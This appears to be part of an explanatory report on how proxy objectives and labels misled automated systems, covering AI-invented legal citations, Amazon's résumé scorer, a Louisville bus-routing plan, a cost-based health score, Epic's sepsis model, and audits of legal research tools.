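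Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about such material. It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to figures that Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software vendor, took from the site.

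The growth may mean that more people are filing invented citations, or that judges are catching more of them. eDiscovery Today doubts the second explanation, because better detection should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument isn't conclusive, because a case can enter Charlotin's database only if somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it. A later search of court decisions cannot recover the fake citations that everyone missed in 2023. Charlotin also warns that the database does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings, and that it includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged.

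These filings involve many different products, so no single company can respond for all of them. Courts have made whoever files a document responsible for checking it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new court rule that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The output of specialized legal research tools also needs checking, since one study found error rates of 17% to 33% even in tools that retrieve real documents before they answer.

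The evidence of failure is stronger for invented legal citations than for Watson or nH Predict, because anyone can check whether a cited case exists. It is less clear how much the model's objective is to blame, because a lawyer who looked up each case before filing would have caught the invented ones.

### Amazon's résumé scorer

A company has no answer key to show whether it hired the right person. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that scored job applicants' résumés from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. One source called the idea a "holy grail". The Week's *Amazon axes 'sexist' AI recruiting tool* reported that the programs were meant to take 100 applications and return the top five.

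The models learned from patterns in résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. In effect, past hiring was the label, and a high score meant that an applicant resembled earlier successful applicants. Recruiters wanted people who would do the job well, which was a different goal wherever the company had overlooked good candidates.

By 2015 Amazon's team had realized that its hiring tool was not scoring candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club, and favoured language more common on men's résumés. Engineers made the models treat these terms as neutral. But Amazon could not be sure that the models would not discriminate in other ways, and by early 2017 it had abandoned the project, according to Privacy International's *After three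 years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union argues in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. The failed repair supports her view, because neutralizing a word does not change the label, and a model can pick up the same pattern from a college, a sport or a turn of phrase.

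The models also returned results "almost at random", according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), republished by Arab News. They were therefore not closely copying past hiring decisions, whether or not those decisions were prejudiced. The case may be as much about a program that did not work as about biased labels, which is the lesson people usually draw from it.

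Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Reuters' sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations and never relied on them alone. Amazon has not published the models or their scores. Later articles mostly repeat Dastin's, so the record amounts to one well-sourced report, which does not establish that any particular applicant was denied a job because of the tool.

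### Bus routes in Jefferson County

Of the five cases, the one about school buses has the fullest record. Jefferson County Public Schools, the district that includes Louisville, Kentucky, has about 93,000 pupils and was short of bus drivers. It hired the company AlphaRoute to redesign school start times and bus routes so that fewer drivers could do the work. The new plan began on 9 August 2023. Some children got home at nearly 10 p.m., according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*.

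The school board commissioned a review that cost the district $224,913, according to WHAS11. The consultants, Prismatic Services, conducted 101 interviews, surveyed head teachers and analysed the buses' GPS data. Their report, *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, includes a planning spreadsheet that shows the objective changing as it passed from the district to the company.

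AlphaRoute had asked the district for its primary objective. The district replied that it wanted to increase efficiency "in order to improve student experience", and mentioned later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's note in response began with "reduce bus count", then covered start times but left out crowding and ride length.

The district had also given rough planning figures, some followed by question marks. According to Prismatic, the official who filled in the form probably did not know the figures then in use. AlphaRoute changed several of them.

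| Planning figure | District's answer | AlphaRoute's note |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time for each pupil to get on or off | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Longest ride | 60 minutes, a target already relaxed | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools, which offer special programmes |
| High-school pupils on a bus | 66, ideally fewer | 55 |

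The last change made it harder to save buses. The others made it easier to plan routes with fewer buses, but harder to run those routes on time. On a run with 12 stops and 48 pupils, the district's figures allow 20 minutes for stopping and boarding, and AlphaRoute's allow ten. If the district's guesses were right, a driver with three such runs and no slack would be half an hour behind by the end of the morning. Arriving five minutes before the bell also leaves no time for breakfast at school, which some pupils depend on.

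AlphaRoute's July plan used 567 buses, compared with 731 routes at the end of the previous school year. The afternoon run differed from the morning run on an estimated 80% to 90% of the new routes. Some buses served two or more schools with the same closing time, so the plan required staff at the later schools to supervise waiting children. Drivers received route sheets of more than 30 pages instead of about 12, without directions from the depot to the first stop. On the first day, 68% of the morning arrivals recorded by GPS were after the bell, although Prismatic warns that some of these may be false readings. The buses covered 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, perhaps partly because the district was carrying more pupils to schools outside their area.

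The district's transport staff could have spotted many of these problems. The transport director asked to join the planning months earlier, and the district refused. Route coordinators saw the final routes in mid-July and worked 35 days without a break to repair them. Colleagues told Prismatic that the director was fairly new and had other problems to deal with, and some thought the transport specialists lacked experience or would not be objective.

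Some of the district's beliefs were also wrong. Its staff told the board that their transport system was among the most complicated in the country, but Prismatic found it no more complex than many others. The district planned seats for all of the roughly 62,700 eligible pupils without finding out how many rode. Drivers counted about 51,100 riders in December 2023. A planner who learned faithfully from the district's managers would have picked up both mistakes.

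AlphaRoute blamed the lateness on about 5,000 stops that the district added after receiving the routes. Prismatic answered that many of those stops corrected omissions. Its estimates for the different kinds of omission add up to 5,018, including 3,000 for pupils the district had allowed to stay at their old schools. But neither the company nor the district could say exactly why staff had added each stop.

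AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, told Louisville Public Media (2024) that fewer than 100 pupils lacked a stop, and called the claim that the plan overlooked two whole schools "100% untrue". He said the company had delivered a finished plan in May and the district then asked for another based on new data. Emails the broadcaster obtained support part of this account, since they show the district sending data for a "final scenario" on 13 June. The company accused Prismatic of being a competitor with a conflict of interest. Prismatic replied that it sells neither algorithms nor routing software, though it does advise school districts on routes and start times.

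The spreadsheet is unusually good evidence because it records the objective before anyone knew the outcome. The evidence about who decided what is weaker, because few officials had kept notes of meetings and some feared retaliation for talking to the reviewers. Kentucky Auditor's *Auditor Ball Releases JCPS Special Examination Outlining a Roadmap for the Future* (2026) also describes a fear of retaliation in the district and the lack of a cohesive plan.

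### Failure rates and causes

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of uses as well as failures. Nobody knows how many filings have been written with AI. If each of Charlotin's 2,184 cases involved one filing, they would make up about 0.2% of a million such filings, but 11% of 20,000. For Watson, the slides listed bad recommendations but gave no count of good ones. Prismatic notes press reports that the Cincinnati and Columbus school districts also had trouble with AlphaRoute's plans, but reporters would have had little reason to cover a district whose buses ran on time.

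Causes are also hard to establish, because several things went wrong together. In Jefferson County the objective was too narrow, the data left out pupils, and managers launched new school choices, start times and routes on the same day. Prismatic concluded that poor project management, implementation, communication, decision-making and contractor performance had all contributed. It could not say how many buses would have been late if the district had fixed only one of these problems. That would require a comparison in which one factor changed and the others stayed the same, and the published evidence on these cases includes none.

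| Case | Main rival to the objective as the cause | A comparison that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | Too few training cases | Train it on many more cases from the same specialists, then see whether doctors elsewhere can use the advice |
| nH Predict | Managers' use of the forecast | Give staff the same forecasts with and without the 1% goal, and compare how patients fare at home |
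| Invented citations | Lawyers who did not check | Compare filings written with the same model in firms that do and do not check every citation |
| Amazon's résumé scorer | A model that barely worked | Test whether the scores predicted past hiring before blaming past hiring |
| Jefferson County buses | Missing pupils and late delivery | Plan the routes again with a full list of pupils and realistic stop times, still using as few buses as possible |

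Most of those involved have a stake in the answer, so their accounts cannot settle the question. AlphaRoute pointed to the stops its customer added, and UnitedHealth points to its staff's freedom to decide. The families suing UnitedHealth are seeking damages, and Prismatic is in the same business as the company it criticized. Outside audits depend much less on either side's account.

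## Audits of medical systems

An auditor with access to a hospital's records can compare a system's scores with what happened to the patients. Researchers have done this in unusual detail for two American products: a score used to select patients for extra care and a model that warns of sepsis.

### A health score that predicted cost

Many American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so the organizations use software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

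"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome its builders had chosen to predict, along with the patients' later diagnoses, test results and bills. Outside auditors rarely get all of this data, and without it they can usually measure an error but only guess at its cause.

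The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3%, and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. If the score measured the need for care, Black and White patients with equal scores should have been about equally ill. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

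The tool did not use race as an input. It used a year of insurance claims to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, that cost averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An audit that compared the scores only with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

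The fault was in the label, a problem Guerdan and colleagues call outcome measurement error. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. All the patients had insurance, but insurance does not provide transport to the clinic or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence of discrimination by doctors and of distrust among Black patients. Suppose two people have the same four illnesses, but one sees every specialist and receives $9,000 of care, while the other misses appointments and receives $7,000. A perfect predictor of cost would rank the first person higher.

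Cost still seemed a reasonable choice. Sicker people generally need more care, so cost and illness tend to rise together. Insurers already record cost to the dollar, whereas health has no single measure. The programme was also partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. But these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a manager who cared only about money might therefore have preferred to predict avoidable costs, such as emergency visits.

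To estimate how many Black patients the tool passed over, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health. They repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the cut-off for a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps used each patient's actual number of chronic conditions, which a working tool would have to predict, so a better label would probably not produce the full increase.

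### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same hospital's data. The models differed only in their labels, and none used race. The researchers tested each model on patients who were not in its training data and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
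|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other models' labels reasonably well, so a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last.

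Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, so in principle they could have corrected the tool's errors. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have produced 26.9%. The comparison gives little sign that doctors noticed the fault and compensated for it, but it does not isolate their judgment, because administrative rules also affected enrolment.

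After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated it on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same score, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers began working unpaid with the company to put a better label into a future version. The test of the new label used stored data, so it does not establish that hospitals now select different patients. That would require a new audit of the people they enrol.

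The better label is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor gets fewer diagnoses as well as smaller bills. The programme's managers also want to find the people it would help most, who may not be the sickest. A nurse's phone calls might do more for someone with two badly controlled conditions than for someone with seven. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hospitals assume patients with greater need will benefit more.

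### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

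Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They found an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total).

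These figures imply that 843 of the patients the model flagged, about 12%, had sepsis. Doctors had already given most of the 843 timely antibiotics. The other 183 had not received antibiotics in time, which is one for every 38 patients flagged. Alerts for those 183 could still have been valuable if staff kept paying attention after so many alerts for other patients. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the university paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021).

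Karandeep Singh, one of the auditors, attributed the gap between Epic's figures and theirs to different definitions of sepsis and its onset. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. With these labels, the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, whereas clinicians needed help with patients whose sepsis they had not yet recognized. Singh did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, but he thought its definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients.

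### How label leakage works

*Label leakage* occurs when a model's inputs contain signs that somebody already knows or suspects the answer. In an invented example, a hospital sends an alert when a patient's score reaches 6.

| Time | What happens | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| 9:40 | The patient has a slight fever | 3 |
| 10:00 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics | 3 |
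| 10:20 | The model recalculates, with the orders now in the record | 13 |
| 11:00 | Test results meet the formal definition of sepsis | 13 |
| 11:20 | The model recalculates, with the results now in the record | 20 |

An evaluator usually takes each patient's highest score and checks whether patients with sepsis rank above the others. Suppose one patient develops sepsis at 11:00, after a doctor has already acted at 10:00, and another patient never develops it and has a highest score of 5. If the evaluator counts every score until discharge, the sepsis patient's highest score is 20, so that patient ranks higher. The sepsis patient still ranks higher, with a score of 13, if the evaluator counts only scores from before the onset of sepsis. If the evaluator counts only scores from before the doctor acted, the sepsis patient's highest score is 3, so that patient ranks lower.

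The 10:20 alert gets full credit in the AUROC because it was correct and came before the official onset. But the doctor had already ordered the antibiotics at 10:00, so they learn nothing from the alert and have one more message to dismiss.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had begun to act. Lactate builds up in the blood of many patients with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

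| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model did no better than guessing. Leakage probably explains only part of the fall, because the model also had less data earlier in a stay. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and patient history. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model lost 0.15 and the simple model lost 0.09, so the difficulty of predicting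 earlier may account for more than half of the drop.

The signs of treatment are also a proxy, because in 47.1% of cases the first sign was a lactate test, which a doctor may order without strongly suspecting sepsis. When the researchers used only orders for antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, the AUROC was 0.55, which is still poor. The results also come from a single hospital, over a period that includes all of the 2021 audit, so the two studies are not independent.

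### Version 2 of the model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. For the cases it caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the health system.

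The damaging result from Michigan therefore does not apply to version 2. According to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

Version 2 still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also needs a blood count to give reliable scores in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria within that hour but had no blood count, and the study excluded them.

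Clinicians could see the alerts in these four systems, which may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by running version 2 on 198,494 visits without showing clinicians the alerts. They had trained it on records from their own nine-hospital system, Mass General Brigham. They scored it against three standard definitions of sepsis, one each from research, hospital quality reporting and public health surveillance. Depending on the definition, 1.2% to 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

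Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test and concluded that performance did not fall significantly before treatment began. That conclusion fits their results for blood cultures and antibiotics. But on the research definition, which they had used to train the model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Another measure of accuracy rose, so this restriction may also have changed the mix of patients.

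The mix of patients also affects the headline figure. About 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. Very few of these patients had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them below a seriously ill patient. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, whom doctors find harder to tell apart, the AUROC was 0.75. With a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of all visits and caught 82% of sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find each case of sepsis.

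A model's measured accuracy can depend on whether its predictions are evaluated per stay or per hour, even when the scores and patients are the same. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2, without local training, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. Using only the highest score from each stay, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. When they checked each hour's score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm, a common way to spare staff repeated interruptions, lowered the hourly AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. The per-stay figure suits a hospital that wants a daily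 watch list, but a nurse who has to respond to each alert needs the hourly one.

### Whether patients did better

A model with many false alarms could still save lives, so some researchers have looked at what happened to patients after the alerts began. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) covers 101,138 hospital visits in one health system. Clinicians could see the model's output for 14,254 of them between 21 August and 26 December 2024. The researchers trained statistical models on the earlier visits to estimate what would have happened in the later ones without the alerts. They expected 1.82% of the later patients to die in hospital, and 1.21% did, a difference of about 87 deaths. There were also fewer long stays and less antibiotic use than expected.

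The study's abstract calls the tool Epic's Early Detection of Sepsis Model and gives no version number. The dates suggest it was version 2, but it may have been the original, which many organizations were still using a year later.

The estimate assumes that nothing else relevant changed when the alerts began. A 2026 review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, lists the usual reasons to doubt such comparisons: existing trends, other efforts to improve care and changes in the mix of patients. This study also compared an earlier period that included a whole winter with a later one that stopped in December. Visits fell from about 195 a day to about 111, so the hospitals may have been treating different kinds of patients, or the study may have counted them differently.

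The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Deaths from all causes were a third lower than expected. If sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths there, as it does nationally, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths to account for the whole difference. The alerts may have helped, but something else probably contributed too.

An earlier before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues (2023) reported that sepsis patients had 44% lower odds of dying in hospital after alerts based on Epic's model began. Dutta and colleagues object that the study relied on billing codes, and that staff looking for sepsis may record more mild cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff record another 50 mild cases and the same 20 patients die, the rate falls to 13% even though no additional patients survived because of the alerts.

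A randomized trial is stronger evidence because it randomly selects which patients' clinicians see the warning. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran one in its emergency department. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that patients whose doctors received the alerts got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital. The results appeared in early 2022, before version 2 existed, so the trial tested the version that had performed badly at Michigan.

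Both findings can be true, because the MetroHealth system also warned pharmacists, and an alert that adds nothing to a doctor's suspicion could still get antibiotics to the patient sooner. Yasir Tarabichi, the trial's first author, told Case Western Reserve University that recent studies had assessed the score in isolation, which was not how a hospital would use it. Epic's director of nursing, in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, credited people, process and technology together. The trial is therefore evidence for the score combined with the staff and procedures around it, and another hospital that installed only the score might not get the same benefit. The trial also ended early because the results were good, and trials that stop for this reason tend to overstate the effect.

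### Goals that change to fit the data

Cost and clinicians' orders were convenient labels because hospitals already recorded them. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) examines how designers justify such choices. It analyses published articles about clinical decision tools that learn from electronic health records, focusing on tools whose labels did not validly measure the clinical goal.

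They found that designers often chose a label because the data were available, and that the resulting tool could not achieve the clinical goal. The articles then cited other goals to justify continuing the work. Loose wording also hid the problem. For instance, the builders of the hypothetical ward system that predicted transfers to intensive care could call it a model of "deterioration". If doctors objected, the builders could reply that it would help with planning beds.

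Changing a goal can be reasonable, and a good tool for planning beds may be worth having, but it causes problems when the hospital still expects the original tool. Because Kernahan and colleagues deliberately chose tools with invalid labels, their findings do not show how common the practice is. Published articles also record how designers presented their decisions, which may differ from how they made them.

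### What an audit can establish

Auditors can test a vendor's claims, and with enough access they can trace an error to the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. Each audit's findings apply to one version in one setting. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with version 2, Michigan would have to send an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so neither could safely use the other's threshold.

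Stored records also cannot show what clinicians would have done without the system, or whether an alert improved a patient's treatment. Answering those questions requires a trial like MetroHealth's, or observation of people at work, such as the fieldwork on Duke University's Sepsis Watch.

The hardest limit is that the research definition of sepsis excludes the patients clinicians most need help with. It requires that someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so, as Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out anyone whose sepsis nobody treated. If the model flagged such a patient and the staff ignored the alert, the audit would count it as a false alarm.

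## Audits of legal research and hiring tools

A lawyer with enough time can check a legal research tool's answers against published judgments and statutes. Auditors of hiring tools have no comparable record of correct answers, so they have had to find other methods.

### The Stanford test

After courts began to fine lawyers for invented citations, the large legal publishers promoted tools that use *retrieval-augmented generation*. These tools search a legal database for documents that resemble the question, then pass them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to its sources. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

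In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims on LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025). They also ran GPT-4 without a legal database for comparison. They preregistered the test by lodging their questions with an outside body beforehand, so they could not later drop the ones that the tools answered well.

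Of the 202 questions, 80 were general legal research questions, some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as whether employers in one group of states must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct.

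Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. An accurate answer had to be correct and properly sourced. They classed refusals, and correct answers without sources, as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
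| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 18% |

Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about a fifth of its answers and the two Thomson Reuters products in nearly half of theirs. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall, but the answers the Thomson Reuters products did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to include an error.

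The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed on 85% of them. Some grades are debatable, but too few to account for all of a 33% error rate.

### Real cases cited for the wrong law

Many of the worst answers cited real cases. In *Robers v. United States*, the Supreme Court decided that a bank's taking the collateral behind a fraudulent loan does not count as the return of part of the money it lost. Westlaw's tool cited the case for the opposite rule. Another of the tool's answers described a court as recognizing players' rights over digital goods in the game Second Life, when the court was only describing the defendant company's announcement.

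Lexis+ AI made a similar error about police searches. A California decision, *Arturo D.*, allowed officers to search a car without a warrant for the identification of a driver who had not produced any. *People v. Lopez* later overruled it, but the tool presented *Arturo D.* as current law and cited *Lopez* in support. A defence lawyer who relied on that answer might not challenge an unlawful search.

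Checking that the cited case exists would catch none of these errors. The lawyer has to open the case, separate the court's ruling from the arguments it describes, and find out whether a later decision has changed the law. Westlaw's tool sometimes made this harder by stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect the software removed citations that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law but kept the sentences that depended on them.

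Legal research tools fail partly because most retrieval systems select text that resembles the question, whereas a lawyer wants a decision that binds a particular court on a particular date. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, so better retrieval would have helped Lexis+ AI more. Westlaw's more common problem, in 61% of its hallucinations, was faulty reasoning, often about relevant documents.

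### The publishers' objections

Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used the wrong product. According to Legal Current's *AI on Trial*, the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to search its own practice guides and to decline other questions. This is a fair explanation for many of that tool's incomplete answers. But Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests to test the Westlaw tool. When it later gave access, the Westlaw tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

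The company also said that its own tests put the Westlaw tool's accuracy at about 90%. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), two lawyers graded each of the tool's answers to hundreds of real questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Different questions could explain much of the gap. Magesh and colleagues chose hard ones on purpose and don't present their figures as the error rate in everyday use, which only the vendors could calculate. They released half of their questions, answers and grades and held back the rest for future tests. They complained that legal AI companies published no benchmark results.

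LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination, and that "linked" meant a user could open the reference through a hyperlink. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool would be free of hallucinations by that standard if it linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case.

A more serious objection is that a wrong reference in a correct answer does little harm, because lawyers read the cases before relying on them. Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw's product management, argued this in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024). He accepted that even a 1% error rate would mean checking every answer, but thought the tools still saved time overall. Magesh and colleagues doubt this, since checking every statement uses up the time saved. They did not measure the total time, and Dahn relied on customers' reports that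 the tool saved them hours.

Two later developments weaken Dahn's argument. In August 2026 Tyler Alexander, who is responsible for AI reliability at Thomson Reuters, wrote in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (2026) that a real case cited for the wrong point can be more dangerous than an invented one, because everything about it looks credible. In October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

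### Later tests of legal tools

The Stanford figures describe products from 2024, which their makers have since changed. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a newer independent comparison in October 2025, a report on legal research called *VLAIR*. Law firms supplied 200 questions with model answers. Vals AI gave the questions to ChatGPT, to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), and to lawyers who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing their source. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

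The rubric gives 50% of the marks for accuracy, 40% for sources and 10% for presentation. It penalizes bad citations much less than the Stanford definition does. The table assumes full marks for everything except the sources.

| Answer | Stanford grade | Vals AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the right sources | Accurate | 100% |
| Correct, but relying on superseded law as a source | Hallucinated | 87% |
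| Correct, with some right sources and some that do not support it | Hallucinated | 73% |
| Correct, with no sources | Incomplete | 60% |

An answer whose citations don't support it could therefore outscore the average lawyer. Vals AI reports only average scores for sources, so it is unclear whether any of the AI products' answers were like that. Either way, a firm cannot read a score of 78% as the share of answers that are safe to file.

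The lawyers lost some marks because their shorter answers left out parts of the model answer. On other questions, they gave worse answers than the AI products. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over nonprofit organizations, the lawyers scored 18% because they explained none of the exceptions and cited a case that was not authoritative. The AI products scored 80% to 100% on that question.

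The lawyers did best on questions that depended on how their profession uses words. One question asked about the remedies in California if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". It left out the word "securities" because a lawyer in that field would not need it. The lawyers understood that the question concerned securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products answered as if it were about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

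Vendors could withdraw before Vals AI published the results, so the averages may overstate the industry's performance. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex, another large research company, agreed and then withdrew, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The test therefore cannot show whether the products in the Stanford study have improved. Vals AI also told each tool which jurisdiction to search, although choosing it is often part of a lawyer's research, and allowed no follow-up questions.

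Thomson Reuters has published results for its newer product, CoCounsel Legal, on its own benchmark. Alexander reports that experienced lawyers reviewed the product's work on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours, and preferred it to an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of them. The benchmark tests whether each cited passage supports its claim, which is closer to a lawyer's own check. But Thomson Reuters wrote the tasks, supplied the reference answers and chose which results to announce.

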